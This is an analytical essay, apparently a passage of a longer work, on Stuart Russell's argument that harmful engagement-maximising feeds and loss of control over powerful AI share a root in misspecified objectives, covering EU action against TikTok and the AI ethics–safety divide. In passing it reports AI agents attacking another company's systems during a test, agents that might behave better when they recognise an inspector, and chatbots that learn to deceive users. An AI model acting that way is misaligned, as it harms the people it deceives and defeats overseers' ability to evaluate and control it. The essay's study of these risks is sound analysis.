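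| Exploitation of data workers | The developer's | No, since the harm comes from how the developer treats workers | Employers, labour regulators |
| Deliberate disinformation | The propagandist's | Not at the source, though a better feed might spread less of it | Platforms, governments, bodies that set labelling standards |
| Loss of control | The developer's, or nobody's | Only if the system really adopts the objective | Developers before release, governments |

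Hostile political content fits the diagnosis well, because engineers can reduce the feed's contribution to it by changing a weight. Compulsive use fits less well, because an endless feed that starts the next video by itself can keep a child watching regardless of the order of the videos.

Bias is only partly a problem of misspecified objectives. Suppose a face recognition system makes errors on 1% of people from a group that supplies 95% of its training photos, and on 20% of people from a group that supplies the other 5%. Tested on the same mix of people, it is right about 98% of the time. Engineers could change the objective so that both groups count equally, but they might also need many more photos of the second group, which a new objective would not provide. Even a system that worked equally well for everyone could do harm if the police arrested people based on its matches alone.

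*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes two research fields that approach this problem differently. AI safety researchers question how designers define objectives, because the effects could be catastrophic, while researchers in fair machine learning question the inequalities that optimisation produces. Both groups can fall into a "framing trap" by studying too little of the surrounding system. For example, a researcher might treat decisions about loans and about jailing people before trial as the same statistical problem, although banks and criminal courts work very differently.

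The diagnosis of misspecified objectives does not fit surveillance or disinformation when somebody wants the harmful result. A camera network that identifies protesters for a repressive government does what its owner wants, and better engineering would not settle the political conflict between the government and the protesters. Job losses are similar, because a system that puts a paralegal out of work by doing the job well has met its objective.

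### Failures of institutions and deployment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a widely cited list of ways AI can go wrong, defines an accident as a case in which designers had an objective in mind but their system produced harmful and unexpected results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the listed problems with real failures and finds that the causes often lay outside the design.

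In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but US accident investigators found that "they rarely did so" and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but was not ready to, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

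Both cars also had technical faults, and the pedestrian might have lived if the software had recognised her. Raji and Dobbe argue that everyone expected such faults, because the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. The other safeguards were meant to catch those faults, but they failed because of how people used them. The Tesla driver had an off switch, which makes the case awkward for anyone who relies on one.

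Another of their cases fits Russell's diagnosis better. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advice tool built on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool learned from official guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. Then regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. IBM had more success with genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded, so one remedy for a bad proxy is to choose a task that doesn't need it.

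Raji and Dobbe also describe a recommender whose objective was reasonable but whose developer caused harm in pursuing it. Netflix released viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and a subscriber sued over the exposure of private information. Netflix cancelled a later contest, but Raji and Dobbe doubt it would have done so without the unusually strong legal protection that video records have in the United States. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, which carried less legal risk and had not meaningfully changed what companies did. Meta's 2026 settlement, which came only after thousands of lawsuits, supports their view that legal liability matters.

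Raji and Dobbe's four hand-picked cases cannot show how often institutions are to blame, and they call their paper an initial investigation. A later paper, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), examines 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, and classifies misuse, unreliable performance, privacy leaks, poor oversight and rule-breaking separately so that each can have its own remedy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons from past technological disasters. It recommends senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for employees who habitually look for problems ("curmudgeons"), none of which changes what a model optimises.

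TikTok developed changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, that group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review does not establish that the changes would have saved him, but it shows that a company can withhold a possible remedy from millions of people, in this case to measure its effect.

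### What regulators want from feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats feeds mainly as a problem of risk management. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including through recommender systems, and to take effective steps against them. Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors. In July 2025 the European Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty, with measures ranging from private accounts by default to changes in recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

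*Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) complained that existing rules dealt mainly with transparency and risk assessment and did not require changes to engagement-driven design. The European Commission began to demand such changes in February 2026, when it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. It wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*). The Commission judged TikTok's existing tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss the time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission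 reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

Another case against TikTok, announced on 6 November 2026, comes closest to Russell's diagnosis because it concerns the ranking itself. The Commission found, again provisionally, that TikTok had failed to assess and prevent "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users interested in sadness or body image more and more videos on those themes. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. With the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, the officials analysed about 20,000 videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They argued that hundreds of videos in a row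 about what someone eats in a day can damage a vulnerable person, even though a single one may be harmless.

The Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by what users explicitly say they want rather than by signals such as viewing time. That would change the objective, whereas removing infinite scroll limits the harm any objective can do. Changing the ranking would help only if TikTok acts on what users say. Officials said pressing "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while, and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

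The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from giving accounts to children under 13. Children from 13 up to 15 could have only "mini accounts" linked to a parent's and limited to an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The act would also ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this ban very weak, because most large platforms already mix survey answers and quality scores into their rankings and might claim to comply without changing anything.

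The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would require companies to let users switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission's own findings about TikTok's time reminders support that objection. Both laws still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

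### What Russell wants from developers

Russell's proposals for powerful AI are closer to the rules for aircraft and medicines. He told the Senate that governments should license AI providers and register their systems, hardware and perhaps their large training runs. A provider would have to show that a system met stated safety criteria before releasing it, and Russell would keep this requirement even if it proved impossible to meet.

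Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore suggested starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, an approach often called red lines. A provider would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological weapons, or defamed real people. Providers would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies. Russell called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

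Russell also conceded that safer designs don't stop people from deliberately releasing dangerous systems. He proposed changing the hardware. At first, chips might run only software with a digital signature from an authorised producer. Eventually, each program would come with a mathematical proof of safety that the chip could check. This might be feasible because very few factories can make advanced chips, but he described the switch as "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

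Most of these rules would do little about feeds. A feed that keeps a teenager awake does not copy itself or break into computers, so it crosses none of the red lines. A ban on infinite scroll would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Russell's own rule might not have covered that attack either, because it withdraws systems from the market and the agents were taking part in a test.

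| Measure | Effect on harm from feeds | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing autoplay and infinite scroll | Could shorten sessions | None |
| Ranking by what users say they want | Changes what the feed promotes | Little direct effect |
| Access for outside researchers | Could show what harm the feed causes | Could reveal dangerous behaviour, unless the system hides it |
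| Making the company prove safety | Already partly required in the EU | Could stop a dangerous release, if a reliable test exists |
| A duty to be able to shut a system down | Little, since operators can already switch feeds off | Large, if the system cannot interfere |
| Chips that check software | Little | Could block unapproved systems |

The biggest difference is timing. Officials spent two and a half years building the tools for the November case against TikTok, and if they win, TikTok can still change its feed. That delay may be terrible for the people harmed in the meantime, but society can recover. A regulator who waited for proof that an AI system had escaped human control would act too late.

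### Outside access and the burden of proof

Two measures in the table, outside access and requiring companies to prove safety, could help with both dangers. Russell wanted researchers to have access to the data and systems of both social media companies and chatbot providers. He gave the example of chatbots that gradually make hundreds of millions of users more hostile towards China and so make nuclear war more likely. Researchers would need this access because nobody could detect such a drift from a handful of conversations, or judge a feed from one person's phone.

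Testing a highly capable AI agent would require more access than testing a feed. Commission officials said that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" to test TikTok, since they could observe what it recommended and examine internal documents. Unlike a feed, a sufficiently capable agent might recognise an inspector and deliberately behave better, so its evaluators may also need training records, internal logs and ways to examine the model itself.

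Even for feeds, observation alone is often not enough. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier audits and found problems with each method. Automated accounts do not behave like real people. Records of real people's browsing cannot show whether social media makes users depressed or depressed people use more social media. They concluded that experiments on the platforms themselves might be the only reliable method, which would require the companies' cooperation. Browser extensions have since partly removed the need for that cooperation.

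The DSA and Russell's proposals also put the burden of proof on the company. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how a company can meet such a duty on paper. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok rated the risk from a group of engagement problems, including repeated exposure to similar videos, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard against repetition spreads out similar videos that break no rules. But as evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that did break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The number of removals doesn't measure how often a sad teenager still sees several sad videos in a row.

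AI developers could make the same mistake by reporting how often a model refuses dangerous requests when the real worry is what it does unsupervised. If companies bear the burden of proof, someone else therefore needs to decide what counts as proof. Regulators can do this for rabbit holes by counting how many similar videos follow the first. There is no equally direct measure of whether a capable agent will accept correction in an untested situation.

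### Would better feeds help to align stronger systems?

If the two problems have the same root, work on feeds might also help with powerful AI even where the laws must differ. Vendrov and Nixon argued for this in a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted recommenders to serve what users would choose with more information and time to think, and they identified several technical problems that this shares with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything people can:

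- resisting manipulation, since intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to game feeds
- learning what people value from ordinary language
- making good use of a limited amount of careful human feedback
- explaining decisions to people and asking them what they want
- understanding how real people and institutions behave

Feeds have billions of users, so researchers could test ideas quickly and on a larger scale than in any laboratory. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for AGI. They combined this with an estimate that doubling the effort on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI by 1%, to get a reduction of 0.01–0.1%. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything, and they could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%.

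They also estimated the direct benefit. People spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life each year. Assuming better recommendations improved that time by 1%, they put the gain at the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. Experiments with alternative rankings have since found almost no effect on general wellbeing.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, replied in the comments that the evidence of harm was poor. He argued that without a clear problem to fix, it is hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. He also argued that people whose main aim is to align AGI should work on whatever helps most with that, and he doubted that this would be recommender systems. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but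 maintaining that their main argument did not depend on it.

They had also named ways success could backfire. People who came to trust well-aligned feeds might hand over important decisions to more capable systems for which the same alignment methods no longer worked. A tool that can reduce anger can also be used to increase it. And a feed that suppresses distressing material might hide news of a genocide, which people ought to be angry about.

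Some research on feeds has since carried over to chatbots. Micah Carroll studied manipulative recommenders in simulation before helping to show that chatbots trained on users' approval learn to deceive them. But much of the help has gone the other way. Language models learned to interpret people's wishes largely without research on feeds, and feed researchers now use them to judge posts. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) describes the method. Researchers take an established measure from social science, such as support for partisan violence, turn its definition into instructions for a language model, check the model's ratings against people's, and add the model's score to the ranking formula. The article suggests that similar methods might help align AI more broadly.

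The paper by Stray and colleagues is the fullest research agenda for feeds. Its 21 authors included people from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC as well as CHAI. They used value-sensitive design, which means identifying everyone a product affects and building in what matters to them from the beginning. By contrast, a law based on risk assessment, such as the DSA, typically leads to fixes after a company has built the system, and it considers only harms. A rule against promoting false news, for example, does not tell engineers which true stories to promote.

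One difficulty they discuss would apply equally to a very capable assistant. Suppose a recommender infers that a user has an eating disorder, and the user asks for dieting videos. Showing the videos may make the illness worse, but refusing overrides the user's stated wish on the basis of a guess about their health. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve this, because they may be addicted, misinformed or resigned to having little. Designers can't avoid the issue by adding up everyone's preferences either, because someone must first decide whose preferences count and which rights a majority may not override.

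Their list of open problems includes measuring long-term effects, finding better feedback than clicks, designing controls that people will use, and settling conflicts between groups. Progress on any of these could help developers decide what a powerful AI system should aim for, but it would not help them find out whether the system had adopted that aim, and feeds are a poor place to study that question. Shah's objection is therefore strong for anyone concerned only with loss of control, although people who want better feeds for their own sake do not need the AGI argument.

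## Did the argument persuade AI ethics critics?

The shared-root claim has not won over the best-known critics of extinction talk, though it ought to appeal to people in AI ethics because it treats some of the harms they study as serious and offers an explanation for them. These critics agree with Russell that existing systems do a great deal of harm, but they blame the companies that build and use those systems, and some call the danger of extinction a fantasy. People in AI ethics do cooperate with people worried about extinction, mostly on policies that both can support without accepting the claim.

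"Persuasion" could mean several things here:

- Endorsing the claim means agreeing that harm from feeds and a loss of human control would both come from misspecified objectives.
- Taking extinction seriously means treating it as a real possibility that deserves research. A critic might do this because of what AI agents did in 2026, without thinking about feeds at all.
- Working together means sharing papers, conferences or campaigns, which people can do while disagreeing about feeds and about extinction.

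AI ethics critics' hostility to talk of extinction is only indirect evidence of how they received Russell's argument. Much of that hostility was a response to two open letters from 2023, and a critic can dislike those letters without ever having considered whether a social media feed resembles a superhuman machine.

### A review of Russell's book

David Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, reviewed Russell's *Human Compatible* for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). He called the book "a major stride in AI studies", partly for its emphasis on ethics, and praised its account of how people misuse AI today. His main complaint about that account was that it neglected the good AI was already doing, for example in detecting disease and responding to disasters.

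This praise falls short of endorsing the shared-root claim, because misuse usually means that people do harm with a tool that works as intended.

Leslie was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He objected that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, the skill of finding means to an end, and then nearly admits that there is more to it. He also found Russell's stories about machines absurd and struggled to see any intelligence in the machines' behaviour. In one story, a household robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In another, an AI system gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner.

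The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The mathematician Häggström (2024) defends it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* against the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who argued in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paper clips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values. The machine might know everything about paper clips and people without sharing our view of which matters more.

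This reply answers Leslie's complaint about the cat and the tumours. The danger depends on what a machine can do and what it pursues, so refusing to call it intelligent would not make us any safer. The reply does not address Leslie's other conclusion, that the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of autonomous technology. Facebook's reported resistance to fixing its 2018 ranking formula supports Leslie's view at least as well as Russell's.

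### The open letters of 2023

In a letter published in March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. That spring the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war in a short statement, which Russell signed.

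The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and two coauthors (2023) promptly rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They wrote that automated systems are already doing harm, and blamed the "people and corporations" that deploy them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

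Gebru and colleagues argue that the harm starts with someone's decision to use a system, and that a machine's objective matters only as part of that decision. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with Russell's comparison of extinction risk to social media feeds, although they were not replying to it.

The critics did agree with some of the letter's proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting watermarks that help people tell real from synthetic media, and complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas. Russell, who disagreed with them about the cause of the harm, also recommended watermarks to the Senate a few months later.

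Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), made a longer case in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and traumatic work for the people who label training data. They do not discuss Russell's example of feeds that maximise engagement, and the closest they come is the spread of hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English.

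The comparison has had little effect on AI ethics critics, perhaps partly because they focus on a different kind of harm. Russell offers social media feeds as common ground, but for Bender and Hanna, the typical harm from AI occurs when a police force or an employer relies on a machine it should not trust. A better objective would do little to help someone the police arrest because a system wrongly matched them to a suspect.

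Bender and Hanna also dismiss rogue machines on technical grounds. They write that language models have "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and compare them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. This is no longer reassuring, because agents built on such models attacked another company's systems in July 2026. A machine can do serious damage that nobody asked for even if it understands nothing in Bender and Hanna's sense.

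The critics' complaint about evidence is stronger. They object that companies publish claims about their models but withhold the data needed to test the claims, which people who fear extinction then rely on. Russell makes the same complaint about social media companies.

Häggström reports that Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* warns that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main authority on AI risk could concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also signed the statement.

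### Had Bender's view changed by 2026?

Bender had moved no closer to Russell's position by January 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she was still more concerned about immediate risks than about harm to humanity as a whole. She goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or about to exist.

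Russell treats a feed as a weak example of AI and a superhuman machine as a strong one. If "AI" is only a marketing term, we learn nothing about either by grouping them under it, and the claim that their dangers share a root may seem to fail before anyone examines the evidence.

Russell has a reasonable answer, because his claim does not depend on what a system is called. It is about systems that choose actions to increase some quantity, and we can check whether a given system does that. Most feeds do, at least to get the next click. But language models may have goals that nobody chose, so it is much less clear that a chatbot and a feed belong to the same class.

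The vocabulary itself also causes trouble. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) observes that the camps describe the dangers in different terms, such as safety, ethics, security or economics, so a speaker's choice of words can reveal their camp. "Misaligned" is a safety term, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains why it bothers people in ethics. Calling it "misalignment" when a biased system deprives someone of a job or a loan sounds euphemistic. The word also suggests two well-defined things that only need to be brought into line, when often people disagree about what they want or have learned to expect too little.

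Russell himself came to regret the term "value alignment", partly because it suggests a perfect match between machines and people. But he has compared feeds with extinction risk mostly in the language of objectives and optimisation, which suits engineers better than someone investigating a police force.

### What the disagreement turns on

Bristow and colleagues argue that caricatures of the AI safety and AI ethics camps are misleading, but they still find a few real differences. The most important is how likely each side thinks it is that people will build autonomous agents they cannot control. People in AI safety generally expect this to become possible if technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics mostly consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including those over money, urgency and whether the other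 side is arguing in good faith.

The comparison with feeds does little to settle whether machines can escape control, because no feed is known to have resisted correction. Someone could accept everything Russell says about social media and still doubt that machines can escape.

The two fields also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as mainly expressing a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics research as giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Suppose a programme could either reduce a tiny risk to everyone or stop a large, certain harm to a poor minority. Two people could agree on the diagnosis and on every number and still choose differently.

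Häggström is less charitable to the critics. He argues that those who reject existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it, and that the explanations they do give tend to fail. He says openly that his sympathies are mostly with the safety side. His charge does not fit Leslie, or Bender and Hanna, who gave reasons that a reader can examine. It fits Whittaker's ghost-story remark better, because the remark is memorable but does not answer the argument.

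Häggström does not use social media feeds, Russell's best-known example, in his own summary of the case for existential risk, although he calls Russell's *Human Compatible* excellent. He argues that people can probably build machines far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon, and that such machines may have dangerous goals unless developers are very careful. For readers who find the paper clip story too cartoonish, he recommends the Production Web, in which competing automated companies gradually stop serving people.

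### A readier audience

The comparison has been more popular inside the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called feeds the first misaligned AIs to operate at scale. Researchers who wanted to align recommender systems have also argued since 2019 that the work would help with more powerful machines, though they already took the danger from those machines seriously.

Altman's support is unlikely to help persuade the critics. Bender and Hanna name him as one of the executives whose warnings draw attention away from real harm, and Bristow and colleagues note that talk of existential risk is useful to companies. A critic could say that Altman's remark admits a problem in a rival industry without hurting OpenAI. The remark could even help the company, since a problem of misaligned machines sounds like one for AI companies to solve.

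Because of that suspicion, the same sentence may reassure one audience and put another on guard, depending on who says it. The suspicion doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, since a convenient claim can also be true.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics object to talk of extinction because they think it takes attention and money from problems that already exist. Russell's approach might seem a good compromise because he discusses social media feeds and extinction together, but a critic could reply that he uses the present harm mainly to draw attention to the future one.

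Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. The people in AI safety he talks to almost never complain about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. This may partly reflect who feels threatened. Bristow and colleagues report that people in ethics see the AI safety camp as better organised and better at placing sympathisers in influential jobs, though some in AI safety dispute the imbalance.

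Whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another is a factual question, and Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. If editors cap the total at 100 and the number about extinction rises to 40, the number about present harms falls to 60. But if public alarm raises the total to 180, with 80 about extinction and 100 about present harms, coverage of present harms grows by a quarter, while its share falls from 80% to 56%. People in AI ethics could then feel squeezed out even though their subject received more coverage.

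Häggström describes two early attempts to measure the effect, both from 2023. Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters appeared, and found quite clear signs of a substantial increase over the rest of the year. This does not show that the letters helped, because chatbots had just become famous, which probably drew attention to every problem with AI. Present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

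Friedrich's experiment deals with that difficulty. People who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems, which is evidence against crowding out in public opinion. Legislators and funders may behave differently because they have limited hearings and budgets. Häggström considers neither study conclusive, but together they make it hard to be confident that talking about extinction hurts AI ethics.

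### Attempts at common ground

Some researchers never accepted that there were two sides. Häggström cites a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that stressed the continuities between near-term and long-term concerns. He now favors dropping those labels, because many experts expect the supposedly long-term danger within a few years. Bristow and colleagues add that bias and inequality aren't short-term problems either, since they will persist for the foreseeable future.

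Bristow and colleagues also list what the two communities already share. Both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, support many of the same policies, and worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse once a technology spreads. Both want to address the root causes of harm. Bristow and colleagues count competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI systems among these causes.

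This suggests a different common cause from Russell's. Feeds and powerful AI agents might both be dangerous because companies compete to release products that outsiders cannot inspect, and rarely pay for the damage. Gebru and colleagues could accept most of that without believing in superhuman machines. It also fits the account of extinction that Critch and Russell published in 2023, in which competition is a major cause. However, this explanation is not specific to AI.

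A June 2023 statement from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), one of the main venues for AI ethics research, shows how far people from the safety side were willing to go. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI harms* contrasts the statement with the two open letters because it focused on harm AI was already doing. The statement called for policy based on existing research and said that tools for building a safer future were already available.

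More than 250 people signed. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Abeba Birhane and Alondra Nelson were among them, as one would expect. But so were several people whose work supports parts of Russell's argument:

- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the theorem on incomplete objectives
- Andrew Critch, Russell's co-author on the taxonomy of large-scale risks
- David Krueger, who studied hidden incentives to change users
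- Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the simulation in which a news recommender polarised its readers

Ó hÉigeartaigh signed too. Neither Russell nor Bender is on the list.

The signatures show that people who study loss of control will publicly support action on present harms. They are not evidence that ethics researchers accept extinction risk, because signing the statement did not require it. It is much easier for someone worried about extinction to agree that biased algorithms do harm than for a sceptic to agree that machines might kill everyone.

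### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Russell has tried to bring the communities together through an organisation as well as an argument. He helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in 2024 and is its president. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's list of speakers included the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could cause human extinction.

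The participants also included Margaret Mitchell, one of the four people who had rejected the pause letter, and Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Their participation is the clearest sign that the association can attract people from the ethics side. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since become an affiliate. But speaking at a conference or joining an association does not mean endorsing its president's theory.

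Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee's report, described the meeting as mainly a gathering of people already committed to AI safety. Its author was worried about the absence of people who oppose regulation, rather than the divide between safety and ethics, but the description still suggests that most of the audience needed little persuading. We also can't tell from the speakers and affiliates which critics refused an invitation and which never received one.

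By January 2026 the association had 136 affiliated organisations and accepted no corporate gifts, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online session with members. Refusing company money addresses one of the critics' main suspicions. The policy priorities in the summary partly combine the two agendas. They include a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, limits on autonomous weapons, protection for children against emotional dependency, and red lines such as a ban on systems that copy themselves. They do not include discrimination or the treatment of data workers, which are central for Bender and Hanna.

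In that session Russell sounded closer to his critics than he had in *Human Compatible*. He blamed venture capitalists for turning American politicians against regulation, and said companies asked for rules in public while their lobbyists worked to gut European law. He favoured making companies legally liable for harm, and said it would be cultural imperialism for one company's or country's values to dominate AI.

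His main analogy had changed as well. He asked members to imagine an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aircraft. The birds sometimes eat the passengers or drop them in the sea. The companies disclaim liability and say they can't guarantee safety because they don't know how the birds work. In this story, the companies are at fault for selling something they don't understand, not for giving the birds the wrong objective. Gebru or Leslie might well agree with that criticism.

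### Do the two communities work together?

Two recent studies tried to measure the divide by examining thousands of research papers, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that the communities seldom collaborate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that the communities' writing is becoming more alike.

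Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keyword and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In their network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. Yet by the same keywords, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had published on both subjects, so the camps are less separate than they appear from the 83.1% figure alone.

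They also conclude that links between the camps depend on a few well-connected people. Their own comparison weakens this. They shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, to see what the network would look like if the labels meant nothing:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between camps that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
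| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the dependence on a few people remains when the labels are random, so it seems to be a feature of AI research in general, where a few authors write with many others. The last row is better evidence of a divide because it shows that safety and ethics researchers are less likely to be connected to each other than they would be by chance.

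Roytburg and Miller also write that safety researchers often blame failures on a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. Ethics researchers also ask whose values an objective represents. If this is accurate, Russell's common root is the explanation safety researchers already preferred, and he was asking ethics researchers to adopt it for their own subject.

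Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They used software to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and measured how close the two fields were in each year. The gap narrowed over time as safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not similarly move towards safety.

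If Russell's argument had persuaded many people in ethics, we might expect some movement in the other direction. But the measure is crude. It picks up subject and style rather than agreement, so an ethics paper attacking the idea of extinction would count as closer to safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

They also read the abstracts and sorted each paper by the risks it addressed. AI ethics and AI safety papers both study unexplained decisions, unreliable tests, weak governance and malicious use. Some ethics papers examine systems that encode human values incorrectly, a problem close to Russell's misspecified objective. But ethics research is still mostly about discrimination and exclusion, and almost all the work on self-improving machines and collusion between AI agents is still in safety research. The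 two fields therefore overlap a lot on ordinary failures but little on those that might lead to extinction.

The two studies are compatible, because people can write about the same problem without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a milder version of this separation "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but don't engage with each other's arguments. IASEAI runs some risk of this. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their paper at its second conference, praised the association for trying to unite the fields but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

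Neither study can show whether Russell's comparison changed anyone's mind, but an experiment could. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who publish at ethics conferences and randomly give each person one of four texts: Russell's passage on feeds, the Production Web story, an account of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, or an unrelated text. They would then ask participants how likely a loss of human control is, what causes the harm from feeds, and whether they would work with safety researchers. If Russell's passage changed only the answers about feeds, it would have failed as an argument about extinction, even among readers who found it convincing.
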